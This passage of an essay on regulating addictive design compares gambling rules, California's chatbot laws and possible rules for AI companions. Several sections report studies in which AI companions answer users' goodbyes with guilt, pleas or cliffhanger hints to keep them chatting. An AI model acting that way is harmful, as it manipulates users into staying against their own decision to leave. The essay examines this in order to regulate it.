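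The Commission's guidance defines celebrating as using effects "associated with a win". A game could therefore play a cheerful tune after a loss, as long as it never played the same tune after a win. Myles and colleagues had suspected that companies would use this loophole, but only five of the games they tested had clearly different sounds for partial returns and wins. The other 17 seem to break the guidance as written, so enforcement is probably the larger problem. Companies may also have been unsure whether a fragment of a winning tune counts as "associated with a win".

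Another flaw in the guidance is that it lists a brief sound among the reasonable ways to tell players the result. Three games played no sound after partial returns, which suits the rule's purpose better but departs from that advice. The 2021 version, which Paterson quotes, added that the sound should be distinguishable from the one for a real win, but the current version leaves this out.

In a second study, 400 British slots players listened to 19 of the sounds that games had used for partial returns, and on average rated 15 of them as signalling a positive outcome. Each participant received £1.50, or £600 in total. A regulator could easily afford to repeat such a test for popular new games.

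Myles and colleagues studied only one operator's website and did not test whether the sounds misled anyone during play. Even full compliance might not solve the problem, because in an earlier experiment they describe, removing the sound after disguised losses reduced players' errors only slightly. Using the same negative sound for partial and total losses reduced errors substantially. Myles and colleagues also suggest displaying the net result of each bet.

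A speed limit is easy to enforce, even if the chosen number is wrong, because anyone can check it with a stopwatch. A rule on what games may "celebrate" is closer to the harm, but it must define the word by how players understand a sound rather than by whether the game uses it elsewhere. Rules for AI companions also need definitions based on how users respond. A ban on making users feel guilty for leaving would miss hints that the companion has one more thing to say, which kept people talking longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A better rule would cover any reply that tends to delay people who have said they want to go, and regulators could test for this by comparing the reply's effect with that of a neutral goodbye.

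### California's abandoned ban on unpredictable rewards

California nearly applied the theory of variable rewards to chatbots. A July 2025 draft of its companion chatbot bill, SB 243, required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) called this a "variable reinforcement schedule", a category that includes the variable-ratio schedule.

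It was unclear what would have counted as a reward. An analysis of the draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), gave the example of unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". These have little in common with a slot machine's payout, because they don't follow any action by the user. If affectionate replies had also counted, almost every companion would have broken the rule, because chatbots' replies vary.

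The draft also required companies to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or use. That rule could have covered a language tutor that suggests daily practice.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the clause restricted speech, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). California would therefore have to show a compelling reason for the restriction and keep it as narrow as possible, the EFF argued. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what every user, including adults, could experience.

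Legislators removed the rewards clause in September 2025, along with a requirement for independent audits. The Senate Rules Committee acknowledged that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill but did not explain why legislators had made them. Free speech concerns may have contributed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced industry groups' objections, which focused on the definition of a companion, the cost of notices and audits, and the risk of lawsuits. The campaign group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support after the amendments. In *SB 243*, its director, Haworth (2025), gave four main reasons, which did not include the loss of the rewards clause.

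### Laws on companions and addictive design

The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours to take a break, but only if the company knows the user is a minor. It exempts chatbots used only for productivity or technical assistance, which probably includes most coding agents. People injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

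Few users may see the reminder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a statistics website's estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service. Even someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would finish an hour before the reminder was due.

In September 2026, California went further with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it, but called the bill an important step in the right direction (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion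 Chatbots*, 2026).

On the same day, California enacted AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to exclude those users. The Long Beach Post reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and also covers notifications and algorithms. The bill began as a complete ban on access for young people, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The EFF argues in *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (Deeplinks, 2026) that the final approach is still effectively a ban.

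An older California law shows how rules written for social media could fail to cover AI. It restricts feeds that use information about the viewer to select media "generated or shared by users". Clips that people post on Vibes seem to fit that definition, but clips that a company's model generates for a single viewer might not. Courts had blocked the law by the time legislators were debating SB 243.

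Other governments have taken similar approaches. New York's companion law requires chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's SAFE for Kids Act restricts the notifications that addictive feeds can send minors overnight. Draft Chinese rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, included a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They also barred companion services from obstructing users who want to leave.

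In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke European Union law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design more broadly.

American courts have become another source of pressure. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by US states that its products harmed children, and to change features such as endless scrolling, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). Neither outcome shows how much any one feature contributes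 to harm. The jury considered one person's experience of whole products, and companies may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

### Possible rules for AI products

The table compares seven rules that governments could apply to AI products. The rule on goodbyes is unrelated to speed, but it addresses the best-tested way AI companions delay people who want to stop.

| Rule | Mechanism it targets | Cost to useful work | Easy way round it |
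|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay between replies | Rapid repetition and too little time to decide | Slower answers to quick questions | Give several results at once |
| Pause after a set time | Absorption and a lack of stopping cues | Interrupted tasks | Switch to another app |
| Ban on randomised rewards | Learning from unpredictable rewards | Small for added bonuses, severe for replies | Present a bonus as normal variation |
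| Limit on notifications | Prompts to return | Missed reminders and finished tasks | Add an emotional appeal to a useful alert |
| Ban on delaying a goodbye | Interference with a decision to stop | Very small | Create a cliffhanger before the goodbye |
| Protective defaults for minors | Any of the above | Less help with schoolwork | Give a false age |
| Duty to test and disclose | None directly | Staff time and research costs | Run a trial too small to find anything |

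### Minimum delays

A limit copied from gambling would have almost no effect on ordinary chat. Someone who sends a message every 30 seconds would not notice a 2.5-second minimum, and even a user who regenerated a reply every five seconds would comply with both British limits. A rule would need a much longer delay to change behaviour, which would also make it more burdensome.

If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users sent 20 messages a week and had to wait an extra five seconds for every answer, together they would lose about 28 million hours a week. A pause after the answer, as in the trial proposed earlier, would take much less of their time.

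The rule would also have to apply to people's actions, not to every request that software sends. A coding agent might call a language model 200 times during one task. A five-second delay on each call would add nearly 17 minutes, even though the user made only one request.

Companies could get round a speed limit by providing more results at a time. An image generator that makes four pictures every 20 seconds produces as many as one that makes a picture every five seconds. Users could also open a second chat. Paterson reports that the Gambling Commission considered requiring operators to stop customers from playing slots in several tabs or on several devices at once, but decided that this would be too complex. Stopping people from using two companies' chatbots would be even harder.

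The existing evidence doesn't justify a general minimum delay for AI products. A limit on regenerating replies in companion apps would be more reasonable to test, since that feature is the closest to a slot machine and a delay would not affect people who were satisfied with the reply.

### Pauses and reminders

The evidence for breaks is stronger than for short delays, at least when the breaks are compulsory, as in the Norwegian gambling study. California's three-hour reminder is more like the pop-up messages that gamblers mostly ignored.

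A timer based on continuous use also misses people who chat compulsively in many short sessions. Someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night will never reach a three-hour limit. Short gaps could also keep resetting the timer for someone who spends most of the day with a companion. A daily total would solve both problems but might interrupt someone using the same chatbot for work.

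Limits that adults set for themselves are easier to justify because they target use that those adults don't want, and such limits reduced use in the smartphone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But people can cancel them when they most want to continue. An app could delay any increase in the limit until the next day, while letting users lower it at once. The limit would need an exception for emergencies, since cutting off someone who is describing suicidal thoughts could be dangerous.

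### Randomised rewards

A broad ban on unpredictability would make AI products useless, because people ask questions when they don't know the answers. Removing randomness from a model's choice of words would not make its answers predictable to them.

A narrower rule could cover bonuses that a company adds to encourage use, such as a rare picture of a character that appears after an unpredictable number of messages. Such a rule would hardly affect useful work. It should depend on whether users can predict the bonus, not on whether the software uses random numbers. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by giving out pictures after 3, 11 and then 6 messages, in a fixed sequence unknown to users. California's draft would have covered this because it mentioned an inconsistent number of actions.

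Experiments on rats give some reason to worry about such bonuses, but nobody has shown that the bonuses cause compulsive use of AI companions. Banning them would also not affect a chatbot that is constantly affectionate.

### Notifications and goodbyes

A limit on notifications should distinguish messages that users have asked for from those they haven't. An alert that a coding agent has finished may reduce compulsive checking, because the developer doesn't have to keep opening the app to find out. A message from an AI companion saying it feels lonely has no such benefit. A company could combine the two, for example by adding "I've missed you" to a reminder about a dentist's appointment, so the rule would have to cover a message's content as well as its purpose.

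The evidence for limiting notifications is mostly indirect, and rarer messages might be more enticing. Sending fewer messages would still reduce interruptions, and turning off unsolicited messages at night by default would protect sleep without affecting conversations that users start.

Britain's Gambling Commission already forbids products from encouraging customers to continue once they have indicated that they want to stop, such as by offering a free game to someone who has chosen to exit. Applied to AI companions, the same principle would prohibit the guilt, pleas and hints that De Freitas and colleagues studied in companions' responses to goodbyes.

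This rule has the strongest direct evidence of the seven, although the experiments did not test for lasting harm. Users would lose almost nothing, since a chatbot could still say goodbye warmly or answer a question the user had asked. The rule would need an exception for urgent safety information. Companies could evade it by ending every reply with a cliffhanger, and a ban on such endings would be much harder to write without restricting ordinary storytelling.

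### Defaults for minors

Most of the new laws protect only minors. There is some reason to think young people are more sensitive to social rewards such as likes. But most of the experiments on speed, warmth and goodbyes involved adults, so legislators are relying partly on the belief that children have less self-control and are less able to judge a product's risks.

Age-based protection works only if the company knows the user's age. Haworth warned that companies could easily ignore a rule that applied only when they had "actual knowledge" that a user was a minor. Another California law reduces this problem. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) explains, developers must request an age signal from the operating system or app store, and a developer that receives one counts as knowing the user's age range even if it deliberately ignores the signal. A child could still get around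 this law by using a parent's account.

Strict rules may also lead companies to exclude young people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California chatbot bill, AB 1064, because he thought its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on use by minors. Turning off unsolicited messages and autoplay by default carries less risk of this, because a company can comply and still offer minors homework help.

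### Duties to test and disclose

A duty to test would produce the evidence needed for other rules, but it would not reduce compulsive use by itself. It would not make the product slower for users. Large companies already compare versions of their products, so they would mainly have to pay for surveys and outside researchers and delay some product changes.

The law would have to set quality standards for the test. A company that compared two versions on only 200 people, instead of the 3,000 or more needed, would have about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and could then truthfully report no significant difference. Regulators should also require companies to register the main outcome in advance and publish the range of effects consistent with the results, so that people don't mistake an uninformative trial for evidence of safety.

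California's existing law requires companies to report, from July 2027, how many times they have referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts, but not whether users have tried and failed to cut down. The audits in the July 2025 draft would have checked compliance with the law, not the effects of the product.

Compulsory disclosure could face a legal challenge in the United States. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary pointed to a 2024 appeals court decision against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial speech. A requirement to publish numerical trial results is different because companies wouldn't have to explain their views on speech, but courts might still treat it as compelled speech. Giving the results to a regulator confidentially might reduce the legal risk, but it would prevent outside researchers from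 checking them.

### Acting before proof

The main reason to act early is that proof could take years while the harm continues. Companies may have little incentive to discover that a profitable feature is harmful, and a regulator that waits for conclusive evidence rewards them for not collecting it. Users are also at a disadvantage. Newsom, quoted by Lecher, said that parents "can't compete with the engineering".

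The case for waiting is that a mistaken rule can slow useful work, restrict speech and push people towards less careful companies. In January 2026, industry groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that legislators should not expand the companion law before anyone had seen how it worked. That is a reasonable argument for delaying complicated requirements, but a weak one for delaying rules on a feature that serves mainly to stop people leaving. Weak rules can also create what Haworth described as a false sense of protection. Parents who believe that a chatbot reminds children to take breaks may worry less, even if the reminder never appears.

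How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it costs. If p is the chance that the rule works, it is worth introducing when

p × benefit if it works > cost.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a product, 50 of them compulsively. A mandatory pause takes two minutes of wanted use a day from each user and, if it works, spares each compulsive user 30 unwanted minutes a day. Users would lose 2,000 wanted minutes a day and avoid at most 1,500 unwanted ones, so the pause isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to work. If only the 50 compulsive users had the pause, they would lose 100 wanted minutes a day, and the rule would be worthwhile if it had a better than 1-in-15 chance of working.

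This comparison treats every minute as equally valuable, although half an hour of lost sleep may matter more than half an hour of pleasant chat. Companies also can't reliably identify the 50 people from usage logs. But people who want to cut down can identify themselves, which is a good reason to require effective opt-in limits before imposing the same pause on everyone.

Governments have enough evidence to ban AI replies that obstruct users who try to say goodbye, to require that unsolicited emotional messages be off by default for minors, and to make large companies run proper tests. They don't have enough to justify minimum delays on all AI products or a ban on all unpredictable rewards, because those rules would cost much more and depend on mechanisms that researchers have barely tested in AI products.

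Governments could also introduce rules in a way that shows whether they work. Britain introduced its five-second limit in a package that included financial checks, around the same time as a cap on slots stakes, so its effect will be hard to isolate. A company that has to limit notifications could instead apply the limit to a randomly chosen half of its users three months before the rest, and ask both groups whether they were using the product more than they wanted to. Legislators could make the rule expire after three years unless they renewed it, which would give them a deadline for reviewing the results.
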